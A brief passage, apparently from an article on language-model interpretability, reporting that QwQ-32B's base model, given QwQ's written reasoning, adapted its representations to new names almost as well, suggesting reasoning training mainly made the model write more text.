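Kharlapenko and colleagues then gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to the model it was built from, which lacked its training in extended reasoning. That model's representations converged similarly but slightly more slowly. Reasoning training evidently did not create this ability to adapt to new names, but it may mainly have made the model write enough text to use it.
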